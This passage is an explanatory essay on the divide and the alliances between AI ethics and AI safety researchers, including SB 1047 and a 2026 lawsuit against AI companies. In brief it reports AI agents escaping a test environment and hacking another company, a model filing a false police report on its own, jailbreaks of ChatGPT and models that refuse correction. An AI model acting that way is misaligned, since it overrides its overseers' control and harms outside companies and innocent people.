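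The paper also makes an engineering argument that doesn't depend on this history. Engineers can test a product designed for a particular job because they know what it is supposed to do. Nobody can specify everything a general intelligence is for, so nobody can test it properly. Many AI safety researchers would agree with much of this argument.

Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* traces AI's "boosters" and "doomers" to common origins. Torres saw these origins as a reason to distrust even safety advocates who want to slow AI down. In a February 2024 podcast that Häggström describes, Torres said these advocates would rejoin the race as soon as they thought alignment was solved.

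In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan accepts part of the criticism. Yudkowsky wants AI research paused indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay would cause deaths. But both assume that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligences descended from humanity can and should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in elections and free speech would be the first thing a medieval peasant noticed. The label can help an outsider see such assumptions. But Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of the beliefs as holding all of them, when an effective altruist may well fear advanced AI without having any interest in becoming posthuman.

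Brennan also denies that longtermism divides the two sides, arguing that people who think AI might wipe out humanity within 30 years will worry about it whether or not they care about people born a million years from now, and that people who don't think so will worry more about something else. Häggström came to a similar view. He still accepts the longtermist case for AI safety but is less keen to use it in public, since it is simpler to say that AI might kill everyone now alive.

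The origins of an idea can't show whether a powerful machine would obey its owners. The critique is stronger on whether anyone should be building such a machine at all, and for whose idea of a good future. Häggström thinks Torres's suspicion has some basis, since the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the statement on extinction and kept racing. But he calls much of the paper "grievance archaeology". Brennan points out that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Torres is therefore much closer to Yudkowsky on what should happen next than either is to Andreessen.

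### Capabilities and motives

Safety advocates had two main complaints of their own. The first was that AI ethics researchers refused to take AI's progress seriously. Bristow and colleagues cite critics who dismissed language models as "spicy autocorrect". In a public debate in June 2023, Melanie Mitchell called existential risk from AI "just science fiction". Häggström replied that someone in 1920 would have said the same about a moon landing in 1969. Plenty of science fiction has never come true, though, so calling a risk science fiction doesn't show whether it is real.

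Häggström also rejects the labels "near-term" and "long-term" for the two communities' concerns. In 2020 a leading forecast put transformative AI about three decades away. By 2024 many estimates were under ten years, so the danger labelled long-term might arrive before courts had resolved disputes over present harms. AI has since advanced further than the sceptics expected, and "autocorrect" is a poor description of software that can break into a company's network. Critics who underestimated the technology could still be right about who was being harmed by its faults.

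The second complaint was that ethics researchers answered a factual question by questioning people's motives. Whittaker called existential risk "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story", and others suggested that companies had raised it deliberately to distract the public. Häggström thinks there is a strong case for moving the money elsewhere if the risk is unreal, but that someone must first show that it is unreal, which he says ethicists rarely try to do.

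He then does something similar. After deciding that his opponents' arguments are weak, he looks for psychological reasons for their view. He suggests that they may have mocked *The Terminator* so often that they have convinced themselves, or that people used to thinking about privileged and marginalised groups may find it hard to make sense of a danger that would kill everyone alike. He admits that this is the most speculative part of his essay, but it doesn't address the critics' arguments, just as calling AI risk a "ghost story" doesn't address his.

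Motives matter when the public has to take someone's word. Most people know about Anthropic's break-ins because Anthropic, which sells the models, described them. That is a good reason to want outside investigators, but not to think the break-ins didn't happen.

### More than two sides

In a paper first published in 2023, Bristow and colleagues describe the two camps as stereotypes that influence the debate but don't fit many of the people in it. They do find some real differences, the deepest of which is about probability. Safety researchers generally expect that people will eventually be able to build agents beyond anyone's control, while ethics researchers think this very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Much of the argument about urgency and money follows from this disagreement. Their values also tend to differ. Safety researchers often want to protect as many people as possible,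 including future generations, while ethics researchers give priority to those who are worst off now.

They also observe that ethics researchers see the problems as social, and so very hard to solve, yet believe developers could choose to do better. Safety researchers see the problems as technical, which should be within developers' power to solve, yet often describe developers as trapped in a race.

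Bristow and colleagues worry that when people sort themselves into two sides, as they did over climate change and Covid-19, mixed positions become harder to hold and each side loses the "surprising validators" who could explain its views to the other. Dori-Hacohen, who believed in existential threats but objected to the pause letter, is the kind of person they describe.

The possible alliances depend on how many sides a writer counts. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) describes three groups. Häggström's third group is the accelerationists, who think the real danger is that regulation will slow AI down. He shows that each pair of groups has been proposed as allies against the third. In the June 2023 debate, Melanie Mitchell and the accelerationist Yann LeCun argued together against Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio. Torres puts safety advocates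 and accelerationists on the same side. Häggström wants ethics and safety to unite against the accelerationists, because both want companies to be more cautious.

### What 3,550 papers have in common

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares what the two communities study. Its 1,770 ethics papers are the full proceedings of the FAccT and AIES conferences from 2018 to July 2025. AI safety has no equivalent conference, so the researchers gathered 1,780 safety papers from an earlier survey and from the websites of 35 laboratories, institutes and other sources. One of the two researchers read every title and abstract, in random order, and assigned each paper up to three risks and three remedies from a long list.

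The ethics papers are most often about discrimination, especially bias in automated decisions, while the safety papers are most often about systems whose design or testing doesn't match what people wanted from them. Ethics researchers frequently involve affected people in their research, which safety researchers almost never do. Safety researchers monitor the written reasoning of AI models for signs of trouble, which the ethics papers don't cover. The two groups share many subjects but usually ask different questions about them.

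| Shared subject | What ethics papers tend to ask | What safety papers tend to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining a system's behaviour | Can people understand a decision and hold someone to account? | Can developers predict and control what the system does? |
| Benchmarks | Do they measure fairness properly? | Do they reveal weak performance, misuse or dangerous abilities? |
| Governance | Who is liable? | Is the system reliable throughout its life? |
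| Training data | Where did it come from, and is any of it illegal or abusive? | How does it affect what the model can do and what it memorises? |
| Human values | How can a system reflect many people's values? | How can a system learn what people want? |

The safety papers have become more similar to the ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that this may be partly because researchers on both sides use AI to help write their papers, which makes their prose more alike.

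The overlap is real, but the study's method probably exaggerates it. AIES drew both communities from the start, but the study counts its papers as ethics research, even one on machines that refuse correction. The study leaves out blog posts, and so misses most of what safety researchers publish first on LessWrong, where more speculative work often appears. Abstracts are also weak evidence of how researchers treat one another, since two people who both study explanations can still despise each other on social media.

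Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways in which people deal with the tension between the two communities. One is *radical confrontation*, which means trying to discredit the other side. The argument over TESCREAL often fits this description on both sides. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh allow that well-researched confrontation can expose hidden assumptions, and parts of the TESCREAL paper did so.

*Disengagement* means refusing to discuss the disagreement. Häggström describes ethicists who open their talks by ruling out anything that sounds like science fiction. Tristan Harris, from the other side, told his audience that he wasn't talking about bias and fairness. A post reproduced by OODA Loop gives a more principled reason for refusing. Its writer objected to journalists who asked about a "schism" between AI safety and AI ethics, and called that framing ahistorical. The two communities did develop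 largely apart, rather than splitting from a single movement.

In *compartmentalised coexistence*, people share a venue but don't engage with each other's arguments. The first AIES conference, for example, held back-to-back hour-long sessions on alignment and bias. This avoided conflict, but someone could attend both sessions without hearing anyone compare the two problems.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend *critical bridging*, in which people state their disagreements openly and work together on the problems they share. The blogger Scott Alexander had suggested one such problem in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release. Users had already found ways, known as jailbreaks, to make the chatbot produce racist slurs and instructions for cooking methamphetamine, despite OpenAI's efforts to prevent both. Alexander wrote that people who wanted less racist AI now and people who feared being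 killed by AI in 20 years should get on the same side, because the leading companies "do not know how to control their AIs". Researchers in both communities now publish work on jailbreaks. A method that stopped them would help both communities, though it wouldn't determine which uses of AI a society should allow.

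## When the two communities campaigned together and when they did not

Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety can both work on jailbreaks without agreeing about anything else. Campaigning together is harder, because they have to sign a single demand and accept that a minister or senator will see it as both communities' priority. Organisations from the two communities have formed coalitions around a shared demand a few times since 2023, but they did not do so at the Bletchley summit.

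### Outside the Bletchley summit

On 30 October 2023, two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners called it "a missed opportunity" in an open letter to Rishi Sunak. The letter's organisers were the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the digital rights campaign Open Rights Group, and Connected by Data, which wants communities to have a say over AI and data that affect them. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) lists Amnesty International, Liberty, Mozilla, the AI Now Institute and the American union federation AFL-CIO among the signatories.

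The signatories called the summit "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of frontier systems, when people were already losing jobs and loans because of algorithms and living under biometric surveillance and predictive policing. They also objected that the companies that built the systems were helping to shape the rules, while the workers and communities most affected had no proper role. They wanted those people to have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table", at the summit and in whatever followed it. Amnesty International (2023) separately asked governments not to base their commitments on "alarmist narratives around AI".

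Cantwell-Corn's list of leading signatories includes no organisation known for work on loss of control. An AI safety group might well have agreed that unions should attend the summit, but it would have struggled to sign a letter that described its own subject as speculation. It also had less to complain about, since the government had chosen that subject for the summit.

Some AI ethics groups did attend the summit. The UK government's official list of attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League and the Ada Lovelace Institute alongside the Centre for AI Safety and the Alignment Research Center. AI Now therefore both attended the summit and signed the letter against it. The attendance of these groups is consistent with the letter, whose signatories had called civil society's involvement "selective and limited", but it makes the TUC's complaint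 stronger than the research institutes' complaint.

People who wanted a wider discussion held their own events. The AI Fringe, a series held in London and elsewhere from 30 October to 3 November, aimed to include more voices and cover subjects beyond frontier AI. Its organisers described it in the AI Fringe report as a complement to the summit, and one founding partner was an AI company, as Faculty's *The first AI Fringe* (2023) notes, so it was hardly a protest. The AI and Society Forum on 31 October, where the organisers of the open letter spoke, was more critical. Coldicutt (2023), inviting people to the forum in *AI Safety is a Social Problem*, argued that AI safety is mainly "an issue of power and influence" and that people too often treat it as a technical puzzle.

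The letter came two days before the summit, too late to change the agenda. During the week in London, each community discussed its own risks separately, as at the first AIES conference but on a larger scale.

### The answer from the European Parliament

Six months earlier, on 17 April 2023, 12 members of the European Parliament had published *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023), which took the pause letter seriously without accepting its tone. They came from five political groups, from the Greens to the conservative ECR, and all were working on the European Union's AI Act. Dragoş Tudorache and Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, signed first.

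The 12 members shared "some of the concerns" in the pause letter but disagreed with "some of its more alarmist statements". Tudorache told Fox News that the call for a pause was "unnecessarily alarmist" but also another signal that the issue needed serious political attention. The members promised rules within the AI Act for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other companies adapt for their own products, but did not ask for a pause. They also asked Joe Biden and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, to convene a world summit, and Reuters led its report with that request (*EU lawmakers call for summit to control 'very powerful' AI*, The Hindu, 2023).

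Their draft law already sorted uses of AI by risk, which suited the concerns of AI ethics. A model like GPT-4 fitted this scheme badly because it has thousands of uses, unlike a hiring program or a police camera, which has a definite use. The members could add duties for the makers of such models without deleting anything about hiring or policing.

In October 2023, rights groups wrote to Tudorache and Benifei about the same bill. Amnesty International's *Parliament must stand strong on AI Act fundamental rights protections* (2023) urged them to hold firm on AI in law enforcement, migration and national security. The rights groups and the signatories of the pause letter lobbied the same negotiators separately, and the Act that the EU adopted in 2024 addressed some concerns of each. It banned or limited particular uses, and it placed extra duties on makers of models trained above a set amount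 of computing. The rights groups got less than they wanted on policing, where governments insisted on exceptions. Britain hosted the world summit that the members' letter had called for, but the letter was only one of many calls for something of the kind.

### Encode and the bail algorithm

Encode Justice, now called Encode, is the most useful single case because it has worked in both communities. Sneha Revanur founded it at 15, and it first campaigned against a piece of software.

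California's legislature had voted to abolish cash bail, under which people who can't pay wait for trial in jail. Courts would instead have used risk assessment tools, similar to COMPAS, to help decide whom to release. The bail industry, which would have lost its business, forced a referendum, Proposition 25, on the law. A "no" vote would keep cash bail.

Many civil rights groups opposed cash bail but still campaigned for a "no" vote on California's Prop 25. Human Rights Watch (2020) published a statement from a coalition that included Encode Justice, rejecting "any use of discriminatory risk assessment tools" and calling for community-run pretrial services. The American Bar Association calls the result "an unlikely marriage" between the bail companies and the opponents of algorithms. But according to KPFA's *Reform groups and prison abolitionists diverge on California’s Prop 25*, groups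 such as Color of Change backed a smaller "no" campaign that took no bail industry money.

EPIC's *California Voters Reject Proposition to Mandate Pretrial Risk Assessment Use* (2020) reports that 56% of voters rejected the proposition in November 2020. The result was a win for opponents of algorithms, and it also kept cash bail in place. It is unclear how much the few hundred teenagers in Encode's first campaign contributed, since the bail industry spent far more. But the campaign had already shown that groups can defeat a measure together while wanting opposite things in its place.

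### What SB 1047 would have done

In February 2024 the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a California bill about AI catastrophes. Encode was one of its three sponsors, none of which was an AI ethics research institute. In California, a sponsor is an outside organisation that helps to draft and promote a bill. The other two were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the group behind the statement on extinction, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic inequality and corporate power.

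The fullest description of the bill is an official analysis from June 2024, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). The bill covered only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, roughly ten times as much as any model then in existence, at a cost of more than $100 million. Its duties concerned "critical harm", which meant:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
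- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- the same scale of harm from a model that acts on its own in a way that would be a serious or violent felony if a person did it;
- other threats to public safety of comparable severity.

| Part of the bill (June 2024 version) | What it required | What it offered people worried about present harms |
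|---|---|---|
| Safety protocol | A written plan before training, with tests and a way to shut the model down | Little, since the tests were for critical harm only |
| Audits | From 2028, a certificate from an accredited outside auditor before release | Official recognition that companies can't mark their own work |
| Incident reports | Notice to the state within 72 hours | Little |
| Enforcement | Court orders, damages, and penalties of up to 10% of a model's development cost, excluding labour, or 30% for repeat violations | A precedent for holding developers liable |
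| Whistleblowers | No retaliation against staff who report violations to the attorney general | Protection of a kind that ethics researchers had lacked |
| CalCompute | A public computing cluster for researchers, startups and community groups | An alternative to a few large companies |

The committee's analysts began their analysis with an open letter in which current and former employees of AI companies warned of risks ranging from "the further entrenchment of existing inequalities" to human extinction. The bill addressed only the risks at one end of that range.

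SB 1047's whistleblower clause had the clearest roots in both communities. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) connects it to Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI and accused it of "recklessly racing" towards AI that surpasses people, and to the Google employees who spoke out after the company dismissed the leaders of its Ethical AI team. Existing law mainly protected staff who reported a breach of state law, so it didn't help someone worried about a danger that no law yet covered. But the bill would have done little for a researcher in Gebru's position, because a paper about bias and energy use doesn't report a critical harm.

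### Who supported the bill and who opposed it

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported California's AI bill, as did more than 100 employees of the leading AI companies. The employees wrote that it was "feasible and appropriate" to test the most powerful models for severe harms (Axios, *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*, 2024). A group of academics that included the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig acknowledged that the bill did not address every risk but called it a "solid step forward". A coalition needs statements like this, because they let people support a bill without claiming that it addresses their main concern.

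Many of the other supporters had become involved in AI because of harms it was already causing. They included the service workers' union SEIU, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women and the parents' group ParentsTogether. Actors worried about digital copies of themselves wanted AI companies to be accountable to a legislature, even though they had no obvious interest in biological weapons. Sunny Gandhi of Encode told The Markup that this accountability was what the companies objected to: "liability is alien to tech".

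Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, along with more than 130 startup founders. The companies said it would drive development out of California and discourage them from releasing models for free, because a developer might be held responsible for what others did with its code. Anthropic wanted changes, and Wiener made several, including dropping the new state agency that would have overseen the law. He told KQED that he wasn't interested in "passing a symbolic bill". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he wasn't certain, according to Wikipedia's article on the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

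Opposition also came from outside the industry. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, publicised a letter from AI researchers at seven University of California campuses, Stanford and the University of Southern California, and another from Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives. Lofgren argued that the bill was skewed towards hypothetical dangers and largely ignored demonstrable ones such as discrimination, misinformation and deepfakes. This was the distraction hypothesis, and CalChamber was glad to publicise it, though it did not want a strict law on discrimination either. Mozilla, which had signed the Bletchley letter, joined the AI company Hugging Face in raising concerns about how the bill would affect openly shared models. People who fear the power of a few companies can reasonably want models to be free for anyone to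 use, and in 2024 this put some natural critics of Google and Meta on the same side as both companies.

### The veto, and a smaller bill that passed

The state Senate had approved the bill by 32 to 1 in May, and the Assembly passed it in August. Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether a system made critical decisions or used sensitive data. An AI ethics researcher could have made the same objection, but it was at least as good a reason to pass a second bill as to veto this one.

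*Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by the senator's office, collects the sponsors' statements from that day. The sponsors disagreed about what California had lost. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund called the veto a gamble with public safety, because catastrophic threats might appear quickly. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action blamed a rich industry that was defending its "exponential profit margins". Gandhi spoke for young people who would inherit the consequences. They had supported the same bill for different reasons and had not needed to persuade one another.

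Four years after the bail campaign, Gandhi's examples of harm were a crashed financial system, a dead power grid and biological weapons, and he didn't mention bias. A critic in AI ethics could say that Encode had changed sides more than it had brought the two sides together. Its later record is more mixed, since it has also campaigned on deepfakes and on chatbots used by children, but it discusses frontier models in the terms of AI safety.

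Encode, Economic Security California Action and a newer group, the Secure AI Project, tried again in 2025 with another Wiener bill, SB 53. Encode AI (2025) described it as a "trust-but-verify" approach, based on the advice of an expert group that Newsom had appointed after the veto. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, civil society groups, unions, AI safety groups and Anthropic supported the bill. By September 2025, its maximum penalty had fallen from $10 million to $1 million, its whistleblower protections no longer covered contractors, and companies could keep assessments of models they used internally out of public view. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. The law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but does not require outside audits.

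A law that Connecticut's governor signed in May 2026 covers whistleblowers at frontier AI companies, AI tools used in employment, AI companions and the labelling of synthetic media, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. It addresses concerns about both hiring software and runaway models. Legislators combined several modest measures, so nobody had to decide which danger was worse.

### Ninety-nine to one

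In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The ban would have set back both communities, because it would have blocked enforcement of laws against algorithmic discrimination and deepfakes, as well as any successor to SB 1047. Congress had passed nothing to replace them.

Encode, the Future of Life Institute, the AI Now Institute and the consumer group Public Citizen all opposed the provision, as did most state attorneys general and many Republican governors. A new nonprofit, the Alliance for Secure AI, launched that June to warn about advanced AI. According to Wikipedia's *Alliance for Secure AI*, it spent at least $100,000 on advertisements in its first month and gave different political audiences different messages. This was a sensible way to run this campaign, because conservatives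 who cared about states' rights, musicians who feared imitation and people who feared extinction only needed to agree on deleting the provision.

On 1 July the Senate deleted the ban by 99 votes to 1. The margin exaggerates how united the senators were, because supporters of the ban, including its main champion Ted Cruz, voted to remove it once they knew they had lost. AI ethics and AI safety campaigners did not win the vote by themselves. The turning point came when Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, abandoned a compromise with Cruz because she thought it would still endanger laws protecting children and musicians.

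The victory didn't last long. A commentary carried by the National Education Policy Center that November describes a renewed push for a moratorium, a leaked draft of an executive order against state AI laws, and heavy spending by Silicon Valley on the coming elections. President Trump signed such an order in December 2025. Unlike an act of Congress, an executive order can't override a state law, but it can direct federal lawyers to challenge one.

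AI ethics organisations also continued their own campaigns. In July 2025 the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League, teachers, professors and racial justice groups formed a coalition against an AI plan they described as "written by and for tech billionaires". A few weeks earlier they had opposed the same clause as the Future of Life Institute, but the two communities still had no common programme.

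### A ban on superintelligence and a new association

That October, the Future of Life Institute organised a much shorter text, the Statement on Superintelligence. It called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was "strong public buy-in" and scientists broadly agreed that people could build it safely and controllably. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio and Steve Wozniak, as well as Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; and Prince Harry.

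The statement drew support across party lines more successfully than across the divide between the two communities. Its condition about public consent resembles the arguments about power that AI ethics researchers make. But the four *Stochastic Parrots* co-authors who had answered the pause letter were not among the prominent signatories, probably because anyone who thinks companies exaggerate what AI can do is likely to see a ban on superintelligence as free publicity for it. The heads of the leading laboratories, who had signed the sentence on extinction in 2023, also did not sign now that signing meant supporting a ban. Governments have not adopted the ban.

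The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, led by Stuart Russell, is the most explicit attempt to join the two communities, since its name includes both. It held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, just before the AI summit there, and another a year later. A professional association can give people a place to argue face to face, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's *critical bridging* requires, without asking them to sign a demand. But without a demand, it is hard to say what the association has achieved.

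### The lawsuit of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new AI models. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) lists the four as Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Alliance for Secure AI, and Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's online safety.

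Public Citizen's earlier work on AI was mostly about present harms. In the autumn of 2025 alone, it asked the government to stop using Elon Musk's chatbot Grok because of its bias and inaccuracy, published a model law on manipulative chatbots for children, and demanded that OpenAI withdraw a video generator. A year later it was in court over the risk of human extinction. It remained critical of the companies throughout. When OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others warned of a "limited window" to prepare for AI cyberattacks, Public Citizen accused them, in *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter*, of fighting the safeguards that would help.

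The break-ins of 2026 made the step easier. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins by describing how hundreds of OpenAI agents escaped their test environment in July and hacked another company's platform, and how OpenAI took days to discover it. It then describes incidents involving an Australian health database, a university library and a false report that an AI model submitted to the Philadelphia police. The false report would have worried both communities, because a model had acted without instructions and a false tip to police can lead to the arrest of an innocent person.

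The plaintiffs then quote the companies' own leaders. Sam Altman said in 2015 that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime, and Amodei estimated a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". The plaintiffs also cite a warning to investors, which Anthropic had filed that same week, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. In 2023 many AI ethics researchers dismissed statements like these as advertising, but the plaintiffs treat them as admissions and write that the companies "are not wrong". Either reading damages the companies. But an executive's guess about the odds is no better evidence in court than it was on a podcast, and the documented break-ins are likely to matter more.

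California's unfair competition law lets private parties seek a court order against unlawful or unfair business practices if those practices cost them money or property. This is why the nonprofits in the case described in ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. California's Supreme Court accepted a loss of that kind from a doctors' association in 2023. The nonprofits also allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's computers. A judge could accept all of this and still refuse to freeze an industry, since a narrower order about how companies run their tests would address the break-ins. No AI ethics research institute is among the plaintiffs.

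### What the joint campaigns had in common

| Campaign | Demand | From AI safety | From AI ethics or groups focused on present harms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley letter, 2023 | A wider agenda and guest list | No prominent group | AI Now, unions, rights groups | Agenda unchanged |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Tests, audits and liability for the largest models | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Hinton, Bengio | Unions, women's and parents' groups | Passed, then vetoed |
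| Against the ban on state AI laws, 2025 | Delete one provision | Future of Life Institute, Alliance for Secure AI | AI Now, Public Citizen | Deleted, 99 to 1 |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | A conditional prohibition | Future of Life Institute, Hinton, Bengio | Few prominent names | No ban |
| Lawsuit, 2026 | A court order to halt new models | Alliance for Secure AI | Public Citizen, Heat Initiative | Undecided |

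(Encode and Economic Security California Action, which sponsored SB 1047, fit neither column neatly.)

The two broadest alliances formed around legislative text. People can support a clause for incompatible reasons, but an open letter usually states its reasons, and signers are expected to share them. The one-sentence statement on extinction avoided this problem by giving no reasons. Precise wording can also provoke opposition, as it did when the details of SB 1047 alarmed defenders of open models.

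A common opponent helped, but at Bletchley the two communities had the same large companies to criticise and still campaigned separately. This may be because a two-day summit has limited sessions and seats to compete for, whereas a legislature can pass a law on deepfakes and a law on frontier models in the same month. Working together to block something is easier still, as in the bail referendum and the Senate vote, because the allies don't have to agree on what should happen next.

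Audits, liability and whistleblower protection recur because each is useful against more than one kind of harm. Buolamwini's work was an audit, and the pause letter called for audits too. But an auditor checking whether a model can help make a pathogen will not notice that it ranks women below men unless the law requires a check for that too. Most of the laws that came out of these campaigns protect against only one kind of harm, and Connecticut's is still an unusual exception.

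It also mattered who was campaigning. Encode, Public Citizen and the unions had members and general purposes, and they had stayed out of the insults of 2023. The researchers who had traded those insults rarely appear on the same list of supporters, even where their demands overlap.

Funding made alliances riskier for groups like these. Opponents of SB 1047 pointed to the effective altruist donors behind the Center for AI Safety, as Fortune (2024) reported, and an organisation known for civil rights work had to consider whether it was willing to face the same criticism. Encode's funding came under legal scrutiny in August 2025, when a sheriff's deputy came to Calvin's door during dinner with a subpoena from OpenAI. Calvin had moved to Encode from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. OpenAI was in a legal fight with Musk and wanted to know whether he was secretly paying its critics. Encode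 said it had no money from Musk. OpenAI also asked for Calvin's private messages about SB 53.
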